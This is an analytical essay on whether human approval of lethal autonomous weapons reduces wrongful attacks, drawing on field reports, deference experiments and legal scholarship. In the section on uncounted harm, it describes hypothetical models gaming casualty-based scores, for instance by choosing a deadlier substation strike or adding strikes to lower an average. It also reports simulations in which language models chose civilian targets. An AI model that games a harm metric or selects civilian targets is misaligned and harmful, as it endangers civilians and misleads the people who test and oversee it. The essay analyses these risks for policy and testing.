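Air defence provides evidence from combat. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification, and partly to crews who were used to relying on its automated settings. The batteries had human supervisors, so the accidents are evidence of weak supervision as well as machine error. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct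 engagements.

CNA cites an early study in which driverless cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars. They were never at fault, but they crashed because they obeyed the rules of the road and did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. A weapon could likewise follow its instructions and still harm civilians who behaved unexpectedly. But early results become outdated, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since published figures showing that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

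### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine and elsewhere

Reports from Ukraine mostly concern drones that finish an attack on their own after a person has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A large improvement is believable because jamming often cuts the link to a drone in its last few hundred metres. But these figures measure whether drones hit the chosen object, and if the operator has chosen a civilian lorry, better guidance makes the wrongful attack more likely to succeed.

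There is less evidence on drones that choose targets themselves. Saker, the Ukrainian company that makes the Scout drone, claimed in 2023 that it had carried out some attacks without a human operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Ukraine had examined captured drones but also had reasons to publicise the threat. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, concluded the same month that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived.

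An earlier case in Libya shows how hard it can be to find out what a weapon did. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that fighters had faced attacks by Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to work without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to choose the target.

None of these accounts includes the number of wrongful attacks. An army can use drone video to count the tanks it destroys, but it can rarely reach the place where a drone hit the wrong vehicle, and the drone's maker has little reason to investigate. The figures from Ukraine therefore provide evidence of military usefulness but almost none of compliance with the laws of war.

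American strikes on Iran in 2026 relied on decision support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites press reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and that civilians were among the casualties. These reports do not show whether the software, the people or neither caused those casualties.

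### What a reviewer adds

Suppose 1 in 100 objects in an area is a lawful target, and a model finds 95 per cent of the targets and correctly clears 98 per cent of everything else. Among 10,000 objects, it would nominate 95 of the 100 targets, but also 198 (2 per cent) of the other 9,900 objects. Only about 32 per cent of its nominations would be right, even though both of its test scores sound excellent.

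A person then reviews every nomination and passes 95 per cent of the true ones. The result depends on how many false ones the person rejects.

| Arrangement | Lawful targets attacked | Wrongful attacks | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Model and a reviewer who rejects 90% of false nominations | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Model and a reviewer who rejects 30% of false nominations | 90 | 139 | 39% |

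Both reviewers lose about 5 targets, but the careful one prevents 178 wrongful attacks and the careless one only 59. Neither result would be acceptable on a busy road, since one attack in five or six is still wrongful even with the careful reviewer. In practice an army would first use other intelligence to choose search areas where targets are more common. If 1 object in 5 were a target, about 92 per cent of the same model's nominations would be right before anyone reviewed them.

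A machine acting alone could also use a higher threshold. To match the careful reviewer, it would have to clear 99.8 per cent of protected objects while still finding 90 per cent of the targets, which means making a tenth as many false nominations while losing only 5 targets. To match the careless reviewer, it would have to clear only 98.6 per cent, which a small change of threshold might achieve. The comparison between people and machines therefore depends heavily on what share of false nominations real reviewers reject.

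### Experiments on deference

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which volunteers played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, though the participants did not know this. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

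The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they reversed it in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identifications in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A plain machine that showed its answer in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

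The loss in accuracy applies only to the half of rounds in which the robot disagreed, because participants almost never changed their answer when it agreed. Although the robot's advice contained no information, it still caused a serious loss over all rounds in the first experiment, with accuracy falling from about 72 to about 63 per cent.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was very different from targeting. Participants could not look at the image again, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Most were only moderately confident in their memory, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Under an approval rule, the machine proposes only attacks, so the dangerous change of mind is from "civilian" to "enemy". Participants were less willing to make this change than the opposite one. The experiments show how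 far uncertain people defer when they cannot check, but not how often trained analysts with a live picture would reject a machine's proposals.

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was correct in a randomly chosen half of cases. With other factors held constant, the probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

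These rates look much lower than Holbrook's, but they include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so if few people switched when it agreed with them, a rate of 25 per cent over all rounds means that about half switched when it disagreed. Switching was also often sensible, because participants had little reason to trust their own answers. In the practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5 correctly, hardly better than guessing.

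In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public sample, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Unlike the public sample, cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

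The 8.3 per cent figure understates the share of false nominations that a cadet would approve, because it leaves out people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice. In practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, about 23 per cent of cadets would have started with the wrong answer and another 8 per cent would have switched to it. Cadets would then have rejected about 69 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and the public about 34 per cent, which is close to the careless reviewer in the example above. A reviewer who rejected false nominations at the cadets' rate and still passed 95 per cent of true ones would raise the share of correct attacks to about 60 per cent.

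Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure covers every easy round with AI advice, including those in which a participant was already right and had no reason to switch. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people distrust good software. Such distrust can still lead to deaths, as in 1988, when, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down.

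The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and they were surveyed three years after the public, so training may not explain the whole difference. They were not under combat stress, nor had they worked a long shift of mostly correct nominations, which earlier research suggests makes people less watchful. Participants were more sceptical in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions. None of those who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But people may not notice or admit that advice has swayed them, and someone who doubts a machine's morals can still trust it to recognise a lorry.

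### When a pair beats either alone

There are more experiments outside the military. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation so that studies with different scales can be compared.

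On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a decision to attack does. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's output, much as under an approval rule.

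For targeting, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the pair with 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

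If this pattern holds for targeting, and if the reported figures for tanks are right, soldiers working with Maven should have done better than soldiers or Maven alone, and a rule requiring human approval would have prevented wrongful attacks. Once machines recognize some kinds of target better than people do, the same pattern implies that requiring a person's approval will lower accuracy for those targets.

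However, lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more wrongful attacks. Most of these experiments let people err in both directions, but someone who can only approve or refuse the machine's nominations cannot add a wrongful attack to them. Requiring approval would increase wrongful attacks only if the commander pursued the refused targets by more harmful means, or if the machine alone, set to a stricter threshold, would make fewer wrongful attacks than the two together.

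Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) question whether the experiments gave people a fair chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 trials. With this feedback, a person and an AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither result was clearly different from zero.

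The difference was larger when the AI explained its outputs. The value of g was 0.30 with both explanations and feedback, though this estimate was also uncertain, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Without feedback, people cannot find out how often a convincing explanation is wrong. Berger and colleagues caution that no study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

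Feedback in combat is delayed and unreliable, which is likely to hinder learning. The Kabul team did not know immediately that it had killed an aid worker. In training, armed forces could provide better feedback by planting false target nominations and telling analysts afterwards which ones they missed. Experiments on people who had practised on hundreds of these would test the best system in which a person decides more fairly than most of these experiments, which used volunteers without that practice.

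### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about human reviewers in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that helped identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli–Palestinian outlet, reported on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew from a sample of several hundred that about 10 per cent had been misidentified.

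The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect. They read a later Washington Post investigation as showing that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

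The second explanation does not exclude the first, because commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and also allowed little time for review. The officers were anonymous, and the military has not released logs showing how long reviews took. If the officers were right, the review could have corrected very few mistakes. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and checking their sex would have removed only the women.

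The claim is at least consistent with the pressure that fast software puts on reviewers. One analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each. This pressure is better documented in the American military. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven's software and 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not show whether each target received as much scrutiny.

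### The size and sign of the forgone gain

The forgone gain is how many more wrongful attacks a machine deciding alone would prevent than the best system in which a person decides. Nobody can calculate it from published figures, but the evidence suggests when it is likely to be positive or negative.

At present, a human decision requirement would probably prevent wrongful attacks on vehicles in places where civilians live. The few figures available show that recognition software fails badly when conditions change, sometimes with high confidence, and that pairs of people and machines do best at tasks where people are better than the machine. This judgement rests on thin evidence, some of it several years old, and assumes that reviewers have time, training and a second source of information. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, an army can easily comply with such a requirement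 on paper and still lose most of its benefit.

In the example, whether human review reduces wrongful attacks depends on the reviewer. Suppose a stricter threshold let the machine clear 99 per cent of protected objects and still find 90 targets. Alone, it would make 99 wrongful attacks. There would be 20 with the careful reviewer, a forgone gain of −79, and 139 with the careless one, a forgone gain of +40. A law that requires human approval without requiring the conditions for a proper review could therefore increase wrongful attacks.

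The gain is more likely to be positive for missile defence, which most of the proposed rules already exempt. It could also be positive where jamming would lead a commander to use a cruder weapon, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

CNA proposed comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, and suggested that a lower rate could make an autonomous weapon a feasible precaution under Article 57. But comparing field rates would be misleading if armies used autonomous weapons mainly at sea and crews mainly in cities. A fair comparison requires a randomised trial in simulated attacks. Independent testers would randomly assign scenes from the same set either to the machine alone or to trained operators using the same model, with both set to destroy equal numbers of lawful targets. The scenes would include a realistic share of civilian traffic, as well as weather,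 places and decoys that the developers had not seen.

The trial would have to give operators the same time and communications link they could expect in war, including periods of jamming. If they refused or missed a lawful target, the trial would have to continue until the simulated force attacked it another way or gave up, because some of the harm from human approval may occur after the refusal or miss. Testers would count the wrongful attacks in each arm and, as a separate measure, all civilians killed. They would report results for each kind of target and setting, since a machine that does better against radars in a desert may do worse against lorries on a road.

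## Whether compliance with the laws of war can be trained and tested for

Testers who compare machines with people in a trial must know which simulated attacks were wrongful. Developers need to know this earlier, because a model can learn a legal duty only from examples of compliance or from a score that measures it. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes this step as converting qualitative judgements into quantitative ones, and argues that AI needs clearer specifications than the law of targeting now provides. The conversion is much easier for some duties than for others.

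### Distinction

Recognising a tank is a labelling task. Two people looking at a clear photograph will nearly always agree, and if they don't, someone can inspect the vehicle. Tanks are military by nature, so the correct label usually determines whether the law protects the object.

Other objects become military through their location, use or purpose. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, gives the example of a hotel that an army is about to use as a barracks. The building may look the same before and after the army decides to move in. Hughes concludes that a commander has to make this assessment, and that a weapon without a communications link may attack the hotel only if earlier intelligence has established its status. A warship that a navy has turned into a hospital ship presents the opposite problem, because a model trained on its shape would still classify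 it as a warship.

People are harder to classify than objects. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, points out that sensors detect outlines, gestures and other "proxy indicators" of human beings. But whether a person may be attacked is a legal question. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A man crossing a field with a rifle may be on his way to an ambush or guarding his goats. A soldier lying still may be unconscious, and therefore protected, or may be taking aim. Anyone who labelled images of these scenes without further information would be guessing, and a model trained on the labels would reproduce those guesses.

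Surrender is more promising because it has conventional signals. Hughes suggests that developers train weapons to recognise raised hands and white flags, and cites a report that a South Korean sentry gun can already recognise raised hands. Soldiers might surrender to a machine, as Iraqi soldiers did to an American drone during the Gulf War. But the weapon would also have to respond correctly after recognising the gesture. The lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard has asked whether it would resume its attack once the soldier's arms got tired. Hughes proposes that it alert a commander, who could send troops, and return to human control in the meantime.

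In an earlier chapter on deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition, Hughes was more pessimistic. He argued that deep learning models cannot understand context and that people can hardly follow how they reach a result, so a model may seem to work as intended when it doesn't. He thought the law would allow these models to select targets in some very narrow circumstances. He concluded that in all other circumstances, fully autonomous weapons should not rely on deep learning to recognise targets unless developers could make it explainable and sensitive to context.

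Since then, developers have built language models that can read an account of a whole situation and give reasons for a recommendation. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The scenarios included problems such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, in 31.0 per cent. Models that identified more constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to failing to notice the constraint.

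These results weaken Hughes's objection about context, but only where someone has already put the context into words. When a scenario's text identifies a building as a hospital, the model has been given much of what it needs to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The models' written reasons are also not quite the explanations Hughes wanted, because a plausible account of a choice may differ from what produced it.

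The test also shows a problem for weapons that act without a communications link, because they must carry their own software. The three smallest models, which ran on a laptop, complied in only 31 to 38.5 per cent of cases. When Li and colleagues compressed them to save memory, the figure fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, and a decision still took about 17 to 20 seconds. A headquarters could use the largest models instead. A small model trained specifically for targeting might also do better than these general-purpose ones.

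### Proportionality and precautions

Armed forces already use software to estimate expected civilian harm from the size of a warhead, the strength of a building and the number of people likely to be inside. After a strike, investigators can sometimes count the dead and compare the result with the estimate, which gives developers errors to learn from. No similar measurement can establish whether three deaths were excessive in relation to the destruction of one launcher, because the law does not specify how many deaths destroying a launcher would justify.

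Schuller argues in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (I/S: A Journal of Law and Policy for the Information Society, 2019) that a weapon's ability to comply with the laws of war depends partly on whether its goals can be put into numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" can be, provided that the weapon can recognise civilians, but a developer would have to find a numerical proxy for "Do the right thing". On proportionality, Schuller thinks most officers would reject bombing an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, and that an army that refused any attack that might kill a civilian would lose the war. People disagree about where the limit lies between these extremes. He does not rule out an objective standard, but says nobody has agreed on one, partly because the law left the decision to commanders and others rarely questioned it.

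Schuller's two main examples concern other duties, distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding unnecessary suffering. In the first, an uncrewed submarine could use radio signals, sounds and movements to estimate the probability that it had found an enemy submarine, and attack if the estimate exceeded a cutoff that people had set. Fixed rules could stop it from attacking in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel. This might satisfy the duty of distinction, because few civilians travel at that depth. The second example is a hypothetical robot that learns how to use a laser to make enemy soldiers surrender. It might learn to destroy their rifles, or to wound one man so that his screams persuaded the others. The law forbids unnecessary suffering but sets no numerical threshold for it, so the designers would have to think of every cruelty in advance and prohibit it. They could restrict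 the robot to killing instantly or waiting, but Schuller thinks this would remove much of the reason for using a machine that learns.

He based the need for numerical goals partly on a January 2018 interview with OpenAI researchers. Developers have since become much better at training models on people's judgements of whole answers, so they no longer need a formula for every goal. They could show military lawyers thousands of hypothetical attacks and train a model to predict which ones the lawyers would call excessive. The training would still use a number, which would measure the model's agreement with the lawyers. If six out of ten lawyers called an attack excessive, the model could learn to report that split but not which group was right.

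Li and colleagues use a similar method for testing. Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist based on earlier cases, and three language models used it to judge the answers. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, more than any other kind. The checklist makes scoring consistent, but all three judges were also among the nine models tested, so answers that resemble the judges' own could score higher. A high score means an answer satisfies this checklist, and another panel of experts might have written a different one.

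Precautions are easier to train for when the options differ only in expected civilian harm. If two ways of hitting the same launcher are equally likely to succeed, the better one is the one expected to harm fewer civilians, and a model can rank them without estimating the launcher's military value. But the law requires only feasible precautions, so when a method that is safer for civilians takes more fuel or time, or is less likely to succeed, someone has to decide how much of that disadvantage is reasonable to accept.

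### A system with the legal tests built in

A workshop paper from 2022 goes further than most in writing these duties as rules for a machine. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical system that follows the steps of a commander's targeting process. It lists the available attacks, predicts the possible results of each with their probabilities, and gives each attack an expected military advantage, MA, and an expected incidental harm, IH. The proportionality test then allows an attack if

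IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest ratio that does not count as excessive. A second rule chooses between targets that offer a similar advantage by taking the one with less expected harm. A third, for minimising harm, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

The values of MA and IH come from human annotators, who score many possible results, for instance on how far each would protect civilian lives. A model then learns to predict their scores. Neural networks may therefore do the perceiving and predicting while explicit rules apply the legal tests, so that a lawyer can see which test an attack failed. Kwik and colleagues would check the networks using accuracy statistics and the rules using formal and legal analysis.

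They call their design optimistic because it puts all the relevant legal tests into one system. They accept that some parts may be very hard to build, such as one that tells combatants from civilians, though they expect software to distinguish military from civilian aircraft in the near future. They also assume that people can score advantage and harm on scales that a machine may compare, but they acknowledge that commanders do not put either into numbers.

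The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose p is 0.5 and an attack has an expected harm of 6. If the annotators score its advantage as 10, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.6 and the attack is unlawful, but if they score it as 15, the ratio is 0.4 and the attack is lawful. The law does not specify the scores or p, so the people who choose them make the proportionality judgement for every later attack without seeing any of them. Hua's standard of optimal predictability would depend on the same scores if a machine had to rank attacks by how likely they were to be proportionate.

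The rule for minimising harm is also flawed, because it selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, even when another attack would do less harm. An attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 100 has a ratio of 0.04, and one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 20 has a ratio of 0.05. The system would choose the first, which does four times as much harm, even if an advantage of 20 were enough for the mission. In this design a lawyer can find the flaw by reading the rule, but testers might never notice it if a neural network had learned the same preference from examples.

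### Harm that is not counted

Suppose a model has to stop supplies from reaching a group of launchers, and its training score falls by one point for each civilian expected to die on the day of the attack. It can destroy either a bridge or an electricity substation that also powers a town's water pumps.

| Attack | Deaths on the day (counted) | Deaths in the following month (not counted) | Total |
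|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Substation | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The model learns to attack the substation, and a larger penalty for each counted death would strengthen that preference. Many lawyers think the proportionality assessment should include foreseeable indirect harm, so the developers should add the later deaths to the score, but those deaths are much harder to estimate and verify. Testers who used the developers' count would give the model a high mark for choosing the worse attack.

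*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports the results of 90 simulated crises in which language models played national governments and chose actions from a list. Each strike on a civilian or dual-use site had a fixed casualty value based on the average of three historical attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 30 for a railway station. All three models chose some civilian targets, with averages ranging from 0.90 per simulation for Gemini-2.5 to 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1. Because the list already included a refugee camp and a hospital, the results do not show whether the models would propose such targets unprompted.

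Drinkall warns that the casualty values ignore population density, the time of day and any warnings, and intends them only for comparing models. They would work badly as a training goal. Military targets have no casualty value, so an attack on a command bunker under a block of flats would count as harmless. A model could also lower, and so improve, its average value per civilian or dual-use strike by hitting more low-value targets. A model that hit one railway station would score 30. If it also hit nine bridges, its average would fall to 7.5, while the total expected casualties would rise from 30 to 75.

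### How many trials a test needs

Even if testers agree on what counts as a wrongful attack, they need a large number of trials to show that such attacks are rare. Suppose that a weapon wrongly attacks a protected object with probability p each time it meets one. If the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a weapon with a rate of p would pass without a mistake no more than 5 per cent of the time:

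(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A low error rate can still mean frequent wrongful attacks. If a weapon passes 1,000 civilian vehicles on each flight and wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000, it will make an average of one wrongful attack per flight. To show that it makes fewer than one per 100 flights, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A perfect record on 136 scenarios, the number that Li and colleagues used, would only show that the failure rate was below about 2.2 per cent.

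The trials also have to be independent. A hundred frames from a video of one lorry are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because the model will probably treat them alike. If 3,000 images show only 30 different vehicles, a perfect score may establish little more than an error rate below about 10 per cent for vehicles. Simulation can supply more scenes cheaply, but the result depends on how closely the simulated lorries resemble real ones.

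Distribution shift weakens the result further, since the calculation covers only conditions like those in the test. Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 trials in summer, but a tenth of the vehicles it later encounters are in snow, and it wrongly attacks 5 per cent of those. Even if its summer error rate is as high as the test allows, 1 in 1,000, most of its wrongful attacks will happen in snow, and the overall rate will be about 6 in 1,000. Testing ten kinds of weather and terrain to the same standard would take 30,000 trials. Kwik and colleagues similarly note that many states condemned Iraq's use of inaccurate Scud missiles against Israeli cities, but the same missile might have passed a legal review for use in places without civilians.

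An enemy can cause such shifts on purpose. If it disguises launchers as civilian lorries, the weapon will start to fail to recognise them, and its developers may retrain it to accept targets that look more like lorries. The retrained model could attack real lorries more often, and the earlier trials would not have tested it. Testers can employ a team to play the enemy, but even if that team finds no weakness in a month, an army might still find one in a year.

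Requiring human approval changes this calculation. Suppose a model wrongly identifies 30 of 3,000 protected vehicles as targets. Acting alone, it would fail the test badly. With human approval, operators would have to judge only those 30 vehicles, mixed with genuine targets. If they rejected all 30, the model and the operators together would have made no wrongful attacks in 3,000 trials, which would put their rate below 1 in 1,000. Testing them together might therefore need only a few hours of an operator's time. But operators may be more alert in a test than in service, and several would have to take part so that the result did not depend on one unusually careful person.

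### Weapons that go on learning

A weapons review depends on tests of compliance with the laws of war, which may no longer apply to a weapon that keeps learning in use. To approve it in advance, reviewers would have to foresee what it might encounter, what it would learn as a result and whether each new behaviour would be lawful. This is probably impossible for all but the most restricted systems.

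Copies of the weapon may also learn different things. If 100 drones each adapted to their own part of the front, testers would need 300,000 trials to check all of them against a rate of 1 in 1,000, and they would have to repeat them after the next round of learning.

One proposed remedy is to keep reviewing the weapon while it is in service. The lawyers Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described a growing consensus for this in 2021. A state would certify the weapon for a limited set of situations, and its developers would then monitor its performance and report changes that might require another review. The objection is that Article 36 reviews are meant to prevent unlawful use, whereas a later review might discover a new behaviour only after it had occurred in an attack. Each review would therefore have to cover everything the weapon could learn before the next one, and developers would have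 to limit its learning accordingly.

Limits on a weapon's learning could depend on what it learns. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle is doing the same task more efficiently. If it learns to fire when civilians are closer than the reviewers assumed, the risk has changed and lawyers need to review it again. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, would accept learning that made a weapon better at recognising civilians, but not learning that loosened the limits set to comply with targeting law. But one change in a neural network can do both, for instance by improving the recognition of civilians in daylight and worsening it at night.

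Other proposals would have the weapon record changes to itself and alert its operators when those changes might require a new review, or stop and ask for instructions when it was not working as intended. A simpler solution is to retrain one model between missions, as developers might do under an approval rule anyway, and install the same tested version in every weapon. The force would adapt more slowly, but its reviewers would know which model was in use.

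### Whether a human decision requirement would stop this work

Decision support would sustain most research on testing for compliance, as it would research on recognition. Drinkall lists American contracts to use language models in military planning. They include Thunderforge, a March 2025 project that drafts plans under human oversight, and agreements later that year with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An armed force that buys such a system needs to know whether the system will recommend bombing a hospital, even if an officer can refuse. Surrender recognition would also remain useful, because a weapon could use it to abort an attack that a person had approved.

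But the rule would reduce the demand for proof of very low error rates. If operators rejected nearly all false matches, a supplier could sell a model that wrongly matched 1 vehicle in 100 and would have less reason to spend years reducing that rate to 1 in 10,000.

Records of operators' decisions could not replace such proof. A model trained on them could learn the operators' mistakes and would then score well in any test that treated their decisions as correct. Decision support would justify paying for many staged trials in which testers knew every vehicle's identity, but probably not for the 30,000 or more needed to show that a machine could safely decide alone.
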